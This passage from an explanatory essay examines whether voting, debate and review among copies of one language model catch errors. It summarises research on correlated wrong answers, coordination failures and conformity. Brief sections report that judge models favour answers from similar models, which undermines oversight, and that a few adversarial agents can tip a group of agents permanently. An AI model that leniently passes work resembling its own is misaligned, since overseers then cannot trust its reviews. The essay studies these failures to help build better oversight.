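When a question has only two options, all the agents that get it wrong give the same answer. On an open-ended question, wrong answers can differ, so the right answer can win a vote without a majority. Suppose five agents answer independently, and each has a 20% chance of being right. If no two wrong answers are the same, two right answers are enough to win, and the chance of getting at least two is 26%. The chance of getting at least three, which is a majority, is 6%.

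This may explain much of the early success of self-consistency. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) infers from a gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that the errors of separate runs are closer to independent than to fully shared. But voting can raise accuracy a lot even if the runs tend to go wrong on the same problems, as long as their wrong answers differ.

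*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested how often wrong answers to the same question match. It used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can either answer directly or reason at length first. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so any difference between the modes must come from the reasoning.

Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning switched on, in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. For the smaller model, two wrong answers to the same mathematics problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. On four-option science questions, the figures were 77% and 65%. The pattern held when Althoubi looked only at questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode.

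Reasoning makes a wrong answer harder to outvote, but it also makes wrong answers rarer. The models got fewer than half of their eight attempts right on 37% of questions without reasoning, and on 14% with it. Across eight models, the two effects roughly offset each other on the main mathematics benchmark, where voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors whether or not the model reasoned. Since the reasoning models had fewer errors left, they gained only 1.1 points from the vote, compared with 3.5 for the others. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed more confident, but none of 280 tests of such methods found a significant improvement over a plain majority vote.

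Some agreement has nothing to do with the content of the question. Ding (2026) audited repeated sampling in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* by shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions, and found that part of the agreement came from the position of the options. If a model favours option B regardless of what it says, all its copies will lean the same way, and more votes won't correct for it.

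### Can a strong majority be wrong?

Bahuguna examined how voting affects accuracy on individual questions. Two small models answered each question 64 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The vote was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

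Voting lowered accuracy on most of the questions, but the average doesn't show this because the losses were limited and some gains were large. A question that the model usually gets wrong has little accuracy to lose, while a vote can greatly help when the right answer is narrowly ahead. Some questions gained more than 60 points. However, the models were weak, and Llama was barely better than chance, so these percentages don't apply to stronger models.

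A large majority did not guarantee a correct answer either. When at least three quarters of Qwen's answers agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. Ding found a similar pattern with GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025, sampled 50 times per question. In 77% of the GPQA results, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when told to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of the cases with that level of agreement.

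Ding's data came from 53 students who wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison with recorded versions and one fixed prompt. On 48 questions, GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the smaller model's did, but were no more accurate.

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they tend to repeat the ones they make. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, with variants of each question that were reworded, translated, or padded with irrelevant text. According to Bahuguna's summary, the models answered about 90% of the questions correctly, but they repeated 60% of their errors in at least 80% of the variants. Most of those repeated errors were identical in every variant. Agents in a team also see a problem in different words, so this test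 is closer to their situation than repeating the same prompt would be. The result suggests that rewording wouldn't have exposed most of the errors.

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models cast votes on behalf of people. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the people it represented, and combining the runs did not measurably reduce errors for the group it represented worst. When a model is this consistent, running five agents costs five times as much as running one and almost always produces the same answer.

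### Can redundancy cut errors to a few per million?

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) are far more optimistic. The name refers to a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Their system splits a job into small actions and has five agents carry out each one. It groups answers that mean the same thing and picks the largest group. If the vote is close, it adds agents, up to 13 in total. They report that when each agent has a 5% error rate, voting lowers the rate to 0.11% with five agents and to 3.4 errors per million with 13.

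These figures depend on the assumptions that runs with different random seeds err independently and that agents which err don't converge on the same wrong answer. For questions with four options, Patel and colleagues put the chance that wrong answers are identical at no more than one in three. Althoubi's figures for two wrong answers, 65% and 77%, are about twice that. The problem also occurs across different models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that when different models miss a question, they choose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

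Patel and colleagues do consider what happens if errors correlate. They put the correlation at 0.42 for runs of one model, 0.18 with more random sampling and about 0.08 for models from different companies, and they used three such models in their evaluation. If a single agent's error rate is *p* and a team of independent agents would have an error rate of *P*, their formula for a correlated team is

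(1 − ρ)*P* + ρ*p*.

The second term largely determines the result. With a correlation of 0.08 and an error rate of 5%, it comes to 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. That is still far fewer than a single agent's 50,000 per million, but it is more than a thousand times the claimed rate. With a correlation of 0.18, the formula gives about 9,000 errors per million.

The paper states that the system can tolerate a correlation of up to about 0.99, but its formula implies that a team of 13 would need a correlation below roughly 0.00005 to stay within 3.4 errors per million.

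Even the figure of 4,000 may be too low, because the formula assumes that errors are either shared by all agents or independent. It doesn't account for questions on which voting increases the error rate. For the five agents in the 100-question example, the formula predicts an error rate of 14%, but the actual rate is 19%.

The 3.4 also appears to be calculated rather than measured. The paper lists it among its experimental results, but according to an appendix, the defect rates follow directly from the binomial formula, the same one behind Condorcet's 94%. For 13 agents with a 5% error rate, that formula gives about 1.0 per million. The real system also doesn't always use 13 agents. By the same formula, at least four of the first five agents are wrong about 30 times per million. If those wrong agents give the same answer, the vote isn't close, and the system accepts that answer without asking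 more agents.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct an error when all the agents share the same bias. Confirming an error rate as low as 3.4 per million would require checking millions of actions against known answers, so the argument relies heavily on the assumption that agents make errors independently. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently at very high levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to assume it.

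## When do agents built on one model make the same choice?

Agents can get in each other's way without any of them making a mistake. Suppose four programming agents read the same list of bugs and each starts on the most serious one. Each choice is sensible on its own, but the work of three agents is wasted.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had parallel copies of Claude write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run. He used no orchestrator, and each copy usually took the "next most obvious" problem, according to InfoQ (2026). This worked while the test suite had many separate failures, because each agent could pick a different one. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which Anthropic describes as one giant task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. To fix this, Carlini had each agent compile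 a random part of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, so that different agents had different parts left to work on.

### Two agents and two jobs

The difficulty already appears with two copies of a model, two jobs and no messages. If each copy picks the first job with probability *p*, they divide the work with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*).

Two copies of a model choosing independently between two jobs are most likely to divide the work when each flips a fair coin, and even then they do so only half the time. If each picks the first job 90% of the time, they divide the work 18% of the time. If both always pick it, they never divide the work. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives the example of two identical robots that start midway between two charging bays. Any rule that sends one robot to the left bay sends the other there too.

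A shared preference helps when the copies have to pick the same job, though it makes it harder for them to pick different ones. If each copy flips a coin, they still succeed half the time. If each picks one particular job 90% of the time, they succeed 82% of the time, and if each always picks that job, they always succeed.

Dividing work gets harder in larger teams. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that if *N* agents choose among *K* jobs with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different jobs is at most

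(1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

For four agents and four jobs, the limit is 9%. It holds for every model, prompt and temperature, as long as all the agents have the same probabilities.

Trying again doesn't necessarily help, since agents that reason alike may react to a collision the same way and collide again. In *LoopBench* (2025), agents arranged in a ring try to choose colours that differ from their neighbours'. The benchmark doesn't compare the agents with simple deterministic strategies because those provably fail at this task.

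### Name a city

To measure how strong these shared preferences are, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models to name a city, a colour, a month and nine other things. Each model answered every question 50 times under each of three sets of instructions. The first asked only for a valid answer, the second offered a reward for matching another player's answer, and the third offered a reward for giving a different one. The researchers also asked 301 people the same questions, with a real bonus available. The table shows how often two answers were the same.

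| Pair | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Copies of a model changed their answers when rewarded for matching. When asked for a positive number, the models answered 1 about 6% of the time without a reward and 79% of the time with one. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such options, now called focal points, which stand out enough for people to choose the same one without talking. According to the analysis in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), players with the same sense of what stands out can settle on one option, as long as something breaks ties between equally prominent ones.

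Copies were much worse at giving different answers than at matching. In their written reasoning, they usually recognized that they should pick something obscure, but this fails if both copies think of the same obscure thing. When the goal was to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time, almost exactly as often as when they were rewarded for matching.

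Comparing two copies of one model with two people is a little unfair, because the people are different individuals. Pairs of different models are a closer parallel, and they came much nearer to the human result. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the reasoning models among them were better at making different choices than the rest.

### Games between copies

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of the same model on a wider range of problems, running about 53,000 games with 13 models. Each game lasted one round. The agents couldn't communicate, but they knew the other players ran on the same model.

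The benchmark was a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the two-job game, the equilibrium that treats both players alike is for each to choose a job by flipping a fair coin. Sinishaw and colleagues scored the result of this kind of equilibrium as 0, the best possible joint result as +1, and the worst as −1.

Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt, a game in which players get the highest reward if both cooperate, but cooperating is risky because the other player might not. In games that reward different choices, it scored below −0.5, as did several other open-weight models. Difficulty in making random choices can't explain these low scores, because the agents stated probabilities instead of picking one option and could have answered 50–50 in the two-job game. When either division of the work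 earns the same reward, a score below −0.5 means that two copies each gave the same job a probability of more than about 85%.

Copies also did fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. An agent that expects its copy to reason as it does has reason to cooperate, because the copy should then make the same choice. But Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test agents that believed they faced a different model, so it is unclear whether this expectation affected the scores. When Ballestero and colleagues told models they were playing an exact copy, the average effect was small and not statistically significant.

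The two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the benchmark in nearly all kinds of two-player game. This is surprising for games that reward different choices, since identical agents can't do better than coin flips in the two-job game. A likely explanation is that the agents weren't quite identical. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the agents had no player number to break the tie, but also describe querying them as Players 1 and 2. An agent that knows its player number can use it to choose differently from its copy.

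Sharing a model helped agents less in larger groups. In games with four to six agents and three options each, nearly every model scored below the benchmark in nearly every kind of game. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of these games because of the cost, so newer models may do better. Yuan and colleagues found a similar decline, for agents without special instructions, in tasks where the whole team must pick the same target at once. If each agent picks the common target 90% of the time, two agents will both pick it 81% of the time, but five agents will all pick it only 59% of the time.

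Copies therefore work best together when they need to fill gaps in a plan the same way. If the specification for the refund program doesn't give a date format, the coder and the tester will probably assume the same one, and their work will fit together. The same tendency led both to count the 30 days from the date of purchase, so it helps only when any shared choice will do. But dividing up bugs, searching different sources and sharing a limited resource all require agents to choose differently.

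### One number, four identical decisions

Some tasks need neither full agreement nor a complete split. If every agent in a team queries the same database at once, for instance, it may become overloaded, so only some of them should. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested a simple version of this problem. Each of four agents decides whether to take part in an activity, without communicating. The group's loss is

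(*f* − 1/3)²,

where *f* is the fraction that takes part. The prompt doesn't tell the agents to choose at random, but if each takes part with probability 1/3, independently of the others, the average loss is 0.056.

The prompt also contained an identifier, a long number unrelated to the task. In earlier tests of single agents, this number affected the decisions of all six models in the study when they reasoned before answering. GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini Flash models mostly treated it as a fraction between 0 and 1 and took part if it was below the target. Ezaki and colleagues also tested three of the models with reasoning switched off, and in those tests the models followed no such rule.

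This is a reasonable way for one agent to imitate a random draw. Its effect on a group depends on which agent sees which number. The table gives the average losses for GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 64 groups per model in each condition, with three calculated values for comparison.

| Situation | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Each agent has its own random identifier or random number | 0.04 to 0.05 |
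| All four agents have the same identifier | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| Each agent has its own identifier, beginning with the time of creation | 0.37 to 0.39 |
| *Calculated:* exactly one agent takes part | 0.007 |
| *Calculated:* independent draws | 0.056 |
| *Calculated:* nobody takes part | 0.111 |

When the agents shared an identifier, 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% if they had chosen independently. Each agent still took part about a third of the time. But four agents that always act together have an expected loss of

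1/3 × (1 − 1/3)² + 2/3 × (0 − 1/3)² ≈ 0.22,

which is about four times the loss from independent draws. Someone who checked only how often each agent took part would have noticed nothing wrong.

The time-ordered identifiers, a common type in databases, caused a different problem. They were all distinct, but they began with the same digits because the researchers created them in the same millisecond. They all came to about 1/157 when read as fractions, well below 1/3, so nearly every agent took part.

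Identical prompts weren't enough to cause the unanimity. Without an identifier, GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected if the agents had chosen independently at the same rate. GPT-6 Luna, which followed the identifier less strictly, was unanimous in only 33% of groups that shared an identifier. Renaming the field from "agent identifier" to "record identifier" also changed the results. 59% of GPT-6 Sol's groups were then unanimous, and Gemini mostly stopped taking part.

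The study tested single decisions on invented tasks, with no tools and no memory of earlier rounds, and 21 of its 89 advance predictions failed. But agents in real systems often see the same number. In the refund team, for example, all three agents might see the same order number.

### What breaks the symmetry?

Telling agents to choose at random only partly prevents them from making the same choice. Ezaki and colleagues told each agent to take part with probability 1/3, independently of the others. When the agents shared an identifier, 61% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with an expected 18% and 40%. When Ballestero and colleagues raised the temperature, the drop in matching answers was not statistically significant.

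Giving each agent its own random number from an outside source was far more reliable. In all 768 answers, the three models took part if the number was below 1/3 and stayed out otherwise. In a related task, agents had to select customer requests at random for human review. Models followed a supplied random number almost perfectly, but without one they selected predictably or hardly at all. Ordinary software can easily generate such numbers.

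Even agents that choose perfectly at random sometimes collide. In the group task, independent draws give a loss of 0.056, while appointing one agent to take part gives 0.007. Appointing agents requires a label that tells them apart and a rule for what each label means. Yuan and colleagues tested the label and the rule separately, using two agents that had ten steps to collect eight objects. An agent got an object only if the other agent didn't reach for it in the same step.

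Calling one agent the leader and the other the follower achieved nothing by itself. At temperature 0, the pair never finished. In another test, the agents followed a procedure: work out whether each object needs one agent or both, put the objects in order, and take the share that goes with your role. They succeeded in 0.7% of attempts without labels, 92.7% with the labels A0 and A1, and 100% with the leader and follower labels. Labels alone also did little in Ezaki and colleagues' tests. When they numbered the agents 1 to 4, GPT-6 Sol's agents took part in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups. The agents behaved differently from one another, but the group remained far from the target of one third.

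Giving agents different inputs helps when they must choose different objects but can backfire when they must choose the same one. Yuan and colleagues showed one agent the objects in reverse order, without giving either agent the procedure. Success at dividing the objects rose from 40.7% to 94.7%, because each agent tended to start at the top of its own list. When both agents had to choose the same object, success fell from 96.7% to zero. With labels and the procedure, the agents succeeded at each task at least 93% of the time despite the reversed list.

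Communication doesn't always prevent duplicated work either, because a message has to arrive before the other agent chooses. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that shared notes while working on libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features, and the second copies didn't improve the best score. They both chose the first feature before either could see the other's attempt. One agent had explicitly claimed the second feature, but the other would have known this only if it had reread the right note. The paper proposes having an adviser assign each agent its work instead.

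## Do agents correct each other when they debate or review?

Agents can correct each other only if they can see each other's work, so many developers have them read one another's answers before the team commits to one. The agents may argue as equals, which researchers call debate, or one agent may review another's work.

### A debate about a treasure chest

Most debates work much like those that Pitre and colleagues studied. The agents first answer separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own in rounds. The team's final answer is usually the most common one after the last round.

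*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one agent corrects its answer after debating another. The two agents must count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent fails to solve the problem with algebra and settles on 225 by trial and error. The second finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and correctly answers 595. After reading this, the first agent accepts the 140 rubies but miscalculates the emeralds and answers 560. The second stays with 595, and a round later the first gives the same answer.

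In its final message, the first agent writes that it agrees with the second and repeats the second agent's figures. It may have found its mistake or just given in, and the transcript would look much the same either way.

An early paper by Du and colleagues raised hopes that debate makes models more accurate. They mostly used three copies of a ChatGPT model and two rounds of debate. The table gives some of their results. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

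| Task | One agent | Vote without debate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| MMLU | 63.9% | not reported | 71.1% |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0% | not reported | 73.8% |

Debate clearly beat the vote on arithmetic. On school mathematics, debate scored 4 points higher, but each score has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. There is no voting result to compare with on the two factual tasks, so some or all of the gain there could come from asking three agents instead of one. Debate also takes more computation, since each debater writes at least two answers and each voter writes one.

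Du and colleagues also found debates in which every agent started out wrong and the team ended up right, which a vote on their initial answers can't achieve. They describe the agents as rather "agreeable", and prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

### Debate or vote?

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from the effect of debate in *Debate or Vote*. They had teams of five copies of a model answer questions from seven benchmarks, and recorded the majority answer before discussion and after two, three or five rounds of it. The table shows average accuracy for two small models.

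| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote among five, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds, everyone reads everyone | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds, everyone reads everyone | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds, each agent reads only some others | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Two rounds, a central agent combines the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The plain vote has the best average for both models, and it also used the least compute of the team methods. It needs five answers per question, while two rounds of debate among five agents need 15, each written after reading a longer text. This difference in compute favours debate. A fully matched test would have let 15 agents vote.

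The averages exaggerate how badly debate did. Most of Qwen's gap comes from the simple arithmetic benchmark, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. Over the other six benchmarks, the two methods tie at about 73%, with debate slightly ahead on commonsense and medical questions. For Llama, the vote still leads by 2.5 points without arithmetic. Choi and colleagues write that debate consistently outperforms a single agent, but in their own results, Qwen agents that debated for three or five rounds scored slightly below one agent working alone.

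Results were similar with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On school mathematics, voting scored 94.3% and the best debate 94.0%, compared with 75.7% for one agent. Choi and colleagues also gave the agents different roles. On school mathematics, a team that included a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist scored 93.7% by voting and 80.3% after two rounds of discussion. On medical questions, discussion scored higher, at 84.2% compared with 82.4% for voting.

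How a team settles on its final answer affects the results of a debate. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared rules for ending a debate and found that voting improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while requiring consensus improved them by 2.8% on knowledge tasks.

### Why talking may change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model of how agents respond to each other's answers. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent counts the answers it has seen, including its own, and adds each answer's count to that answer's weight.

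Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five first answers are right. Each agent then adds 3 to its weight for the right answer and 2 to its weight for the wrong one, which gives 9 and 6, still 60%. If four answers are right, the probability rises to 67%, and if only two are, it falls to 53%. Over many questions, these shifts cancel out. This kind of process is called a martingale, meaning that the expected value after the next step equals the present value.

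In this model, the gain in accuracy comes from voting. Before any discussion, each agent is right 60% of the time on average, and a majority vote among the five is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of discussion, the agents' average accuracy is still 60%, but the vote's accuracy falls to 67.5% because the agents have all read the same five answers and their errors have become correlated.

The proof assumes that each agent is, on average, as likely to be right as the agents whose responses it reads. This holds for copies of one model that start with the same material and all read each other. The proof also makes a more doubtful assumption, that agents only count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a right answer carries no more weight than a wrong one.

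Some questions clearly break that assumption. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, six positive integers stand on the faces of a cube, and each corner gets the product of the three faces that meet there. The corners add up to 1001, and the task is to find the sum of the faces. Three agents gave three different answers, so a vote would have been a tie, but after one exchange all three chose the right one, 31. The paper leaves out their reasoning, but the answer has a short proof. The sums of the three pairs of opposite faces multiply to 1001. Since 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13, and each sum is at least 2, the sums must be 7, 11 and 13, which add up to 31. An agent that couldn't find this argument might still recognise it as valid, in which case one right agent should have more influence than two wrong ones.

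The assumptions also fail when the agents know different things, as in the hidden-profile tasks, because a message can then contain a fact the receiving agent lacks. Any improvement may come from that fact rather than from the argument itself. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a theorem by Ao and colleagues that if two arrangements give the agents different information, nobody can tell from the results alone whether better coordination made the difference.

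Choi and colleagues report that their agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round. Arithmetic looks like an exception. A single Qwen agent got 81.4% of the arithmetic questions right, but after three rounds of debate, the vote of five agents was right on only 67%. If the agents had still averaged 81% individually, their vote could hardly have been that inaccurate, so discussion probably made each of them worse at arithmetic on average.

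To test what debate could achieve if right answers had more influence, Choi and colleagues froze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy rose from about 71% to 83%. This method requires knowing the right answer, and it also preserves lucky guesses. They then tried two versions that a developer could use in practice. In one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, an agent copied that majority 30% of the time. Both did better than ordinary debate, but neither reached the 76.9% achieved by voting without discussion.

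### Giving up the right answer

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that debate often makes agents less accurate. If wrong answers persuade as well as right ones, debate should waste money without lowering the individual agents' accuracy. In the study, three agents debated for two rounds on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, with five repetitions. The table compares the majority vote of the same-model teams before and after the debate.

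| Team | Commonsense questions | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Mistral 7B | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Three copies of GPT-4o mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |

Debate made almost no difference to the accuracy of GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the three models, but the two weaker models lost accuracy in five of their six comparisons. Many of these changes are small next to the margins of error, though their direction is fairly consistent. Wynn and colleagues also tested seven mixed teams, and on the commonsense questions all ten teams did worse after debating.

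More agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. This doesn't by itself show that bad arguments are more convincing than good ones. An agent that is right 80% of the time has four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so if it changed both at the same rate, most of its changes would be from right to wrong.

In the clearest pattern, agents were more likely to drop a right answer the fewer other agents shared it. Switching can be reasonable, because two other agents agreeing on a different answer is some evidence against one's own. But that evidence is weaker than it looks when the two are copies of the same model and share its blind spots.

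Wynn and colleagues tried to stop agents from abandoning right answers by telling them they would earn a payoff for correct answers and nothing for agreement. The number of abandoned right answers didn't fall significantly, and in many cases it rose.

These are small models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be less easily swayed. But the reasoning models in Mansuri and colleagues' 2026 experiments still readily adopted the majority's answer.

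### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

Agents in a debate see both the reasons for an answer and how many agents support it. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, isolated the effect of the number of supporters by having agents choose between two options with no reason to prefer either. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 under a slightly different title, and press reports then described 1,000 AI agents reaching agreement on their own.

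Each agent starts with one of the two options at random. The software repeatedly picks one agent, shows it what all the others currently support, and asks it to choose again. If *m* is the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, the probability that an agent chooses the first is close to

½[tanh(β*m*) + 1].

The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, depends on the model and the size of the group. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest. Suppose 60% of the agents support the first option, so that *m* is 0.2. With β = 1, the next agent chooses that option about 60% of the time, so the split stays about the same. With β = 3.75, a value that fits groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents well, the next agent chooses it 82% of the time, and a small lead soon becomes unanimity.

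In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, the tendency to follow the majority (β) weakens as the group grows, and groups above a certain size don't reach agreement in a reasonable time. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, and found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000.

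The study's models date from 2024 or earlier, and in the 2025 version of the paper the timing for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run. The University of Konstanz's press release, which AlphaGalileo carried as *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compares the limit with the 150 to 200 people a person can maintain relationships with. The comparison doesn't mean much, because choosing between two labels is much easier than maintaining a relationship. There also may not be one size at which groups start to behave differently. In August 2026, City St George's, a university in London, reported on a related experiment in which that size depended on the model and on what the agents were deciding.

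Unanimity does no harm when any choice will do, but the result matters for debate because it shows that a group can agree completely without any evidence.

A follow-up tested options that models do have opinions about. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave nine models 100 pairs of opposing positions and added a bias *h* to the formula:

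½[tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + 1].

For example, with β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group picks the position it leans towards 69% of the time. If 95% of the group takes the other position, that falls to 6%. A group that starts with such a majority can stay there, even though every agent leans towards the minority position.

This happened in the experiments, but not for every pair. When groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved to the first. When 90% of the agents started with the second, nearly every group stayed with it. Groups of the same model always settled on renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting split. According to the fitted formula, the wrong majority could persist for over 60% of the pairs with Gemma and about 30% with ChatGPT.

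The paper calls such a group misaligned, meaning only that it holds the opposite of the position it would reach from an even split. Neither position has to be harmful or false. The paper also warns that "small numbers of adversarial agents" can tip a group permanently. In its main example, 35 agents that never changed their position tipped 50 others, so they made up 41% of all the agents. On the energy question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

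When agents follow the majority this strongly, discussion works rather like a vote that takes longer and uses more compute. It moves individual agents to the answer most of them started with, whether or not that answer is right. It also makes their final agreement less informative than their agreement before the discussion.

### Can one copy check another's work?

A reviewer has a narrower job than a debater, which is to read one piece of work and decide whether anything is wrong with it. The simplest way to do this is to solve the problem again and compare the answers.

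Suppose one copy of a model answers the 100 two-choice questions used earlier to explain voting, and a second copy reviews its answers. The model makes occasional slips on 80 of the questions and has a misconception about the other 20. The first copy gets 20 wrong. The second copy answers the questions independently and objects wherever its own answer differs. On average, it objects to 14 answers, of which seven are wrong and seven are right.

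Whenever two copies with the same material disagree on a two-choice question, as in this example, each is equally likely to be right. An objection is a useful sign that somebody should look more closely, but replacing the writer's answer with the reviewer's doesn't make it more likely to be right. Thirteen of the 20 mistakes also pass without any objection. To do better, the reviewer needs some advantage over the writer. For example, it may be able to run the program, or the answer may be a proof that is easier to check than to find.

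Du and colleagues had a single agent criticise and revise its own first answer. Its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 72.1% on arithmetic and from 66.0% to 68.3% on biographies, but fell from 77.0% to 75.0% on school mathematics and from 63.9% to 57.7% on MMLU. Most of these changes are within the margins of error, so the results show only that self-review didn't help reliably.

Having one copy judge the work of several can be less accurate than taking a vote. In Choi and colleagues' centralised debates, a central agent read the others' answers and wrote a combined one. On arithmetic, the vote among five Qwen agents was right 99% of the time, but two rounds with the central agent lowered this to 43%. An agent that rewrites an answer can introduce a new mistake, which a vote can't do. On the medical questions, the central agent did slightly better than the vote, at 81.6% against 79.4%.

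On another benchmark in the same study, agents judged which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. One Qwen agent agreed with people 47.7% of the time, a vote among agents 48.7%, and two rounds of full debate 49.7%, all close to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding judges or discussion didn't help when the model couldn't tell good replies from bad ones on its own.

### Judges that prefer their own kind

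A reviewer may also be too lenient towards work that resembles its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models scoring other models' answers favour models similar to themselves.

Measuring similarity takes some care, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by both being right. The paper therefore uses a measure called CAPA, which adjusts agreement for chance. The usual way to make such an adjustment, as in the Cohen's kappa that Cemri and colleagues used for their annotators, is

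(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of two-choice questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 95%, their agreement adjusted for chance is (0.95 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. Two models that are each right 60% of the time would agree on only 52% by chance, so 95% agreement would give an adjusted figure of about 0.90. A similarity measure based on raw agreement would give both pairs the same score.

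The preference extends beyond a judge's own answers to those of similar models. One judge, the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, scored models that included 38 others from several companies, ranging from 135 million to 72 billion parameters. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the writer is about as similar to the writer as a judge can be. If the finding carries over from scoring answers to looking for faults, such a reviewer will be most lenient towards the mistakes it would have made itself.

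Giving the reviewer a fresh context addresses a different problem, the influence of earlier arguments. A reviewer whose context includes a confident argument for treating every day as 24 hours long is more likely to reason the same way than one that sees only the code and the returns policy. This influence may be why self-review let most credible false claims through in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

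When Sumner moved Bun to Rust, his reviewers had fresh contexts. His account doesn't compare them with reviewers who had read the writer's reasoning, so it doesn't show how much the fresh contexts helped. A fresh context also doesn't change the model's habits, so a second copy may still overlook the clock changes.

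## Does mixing different models make mistakes independent?

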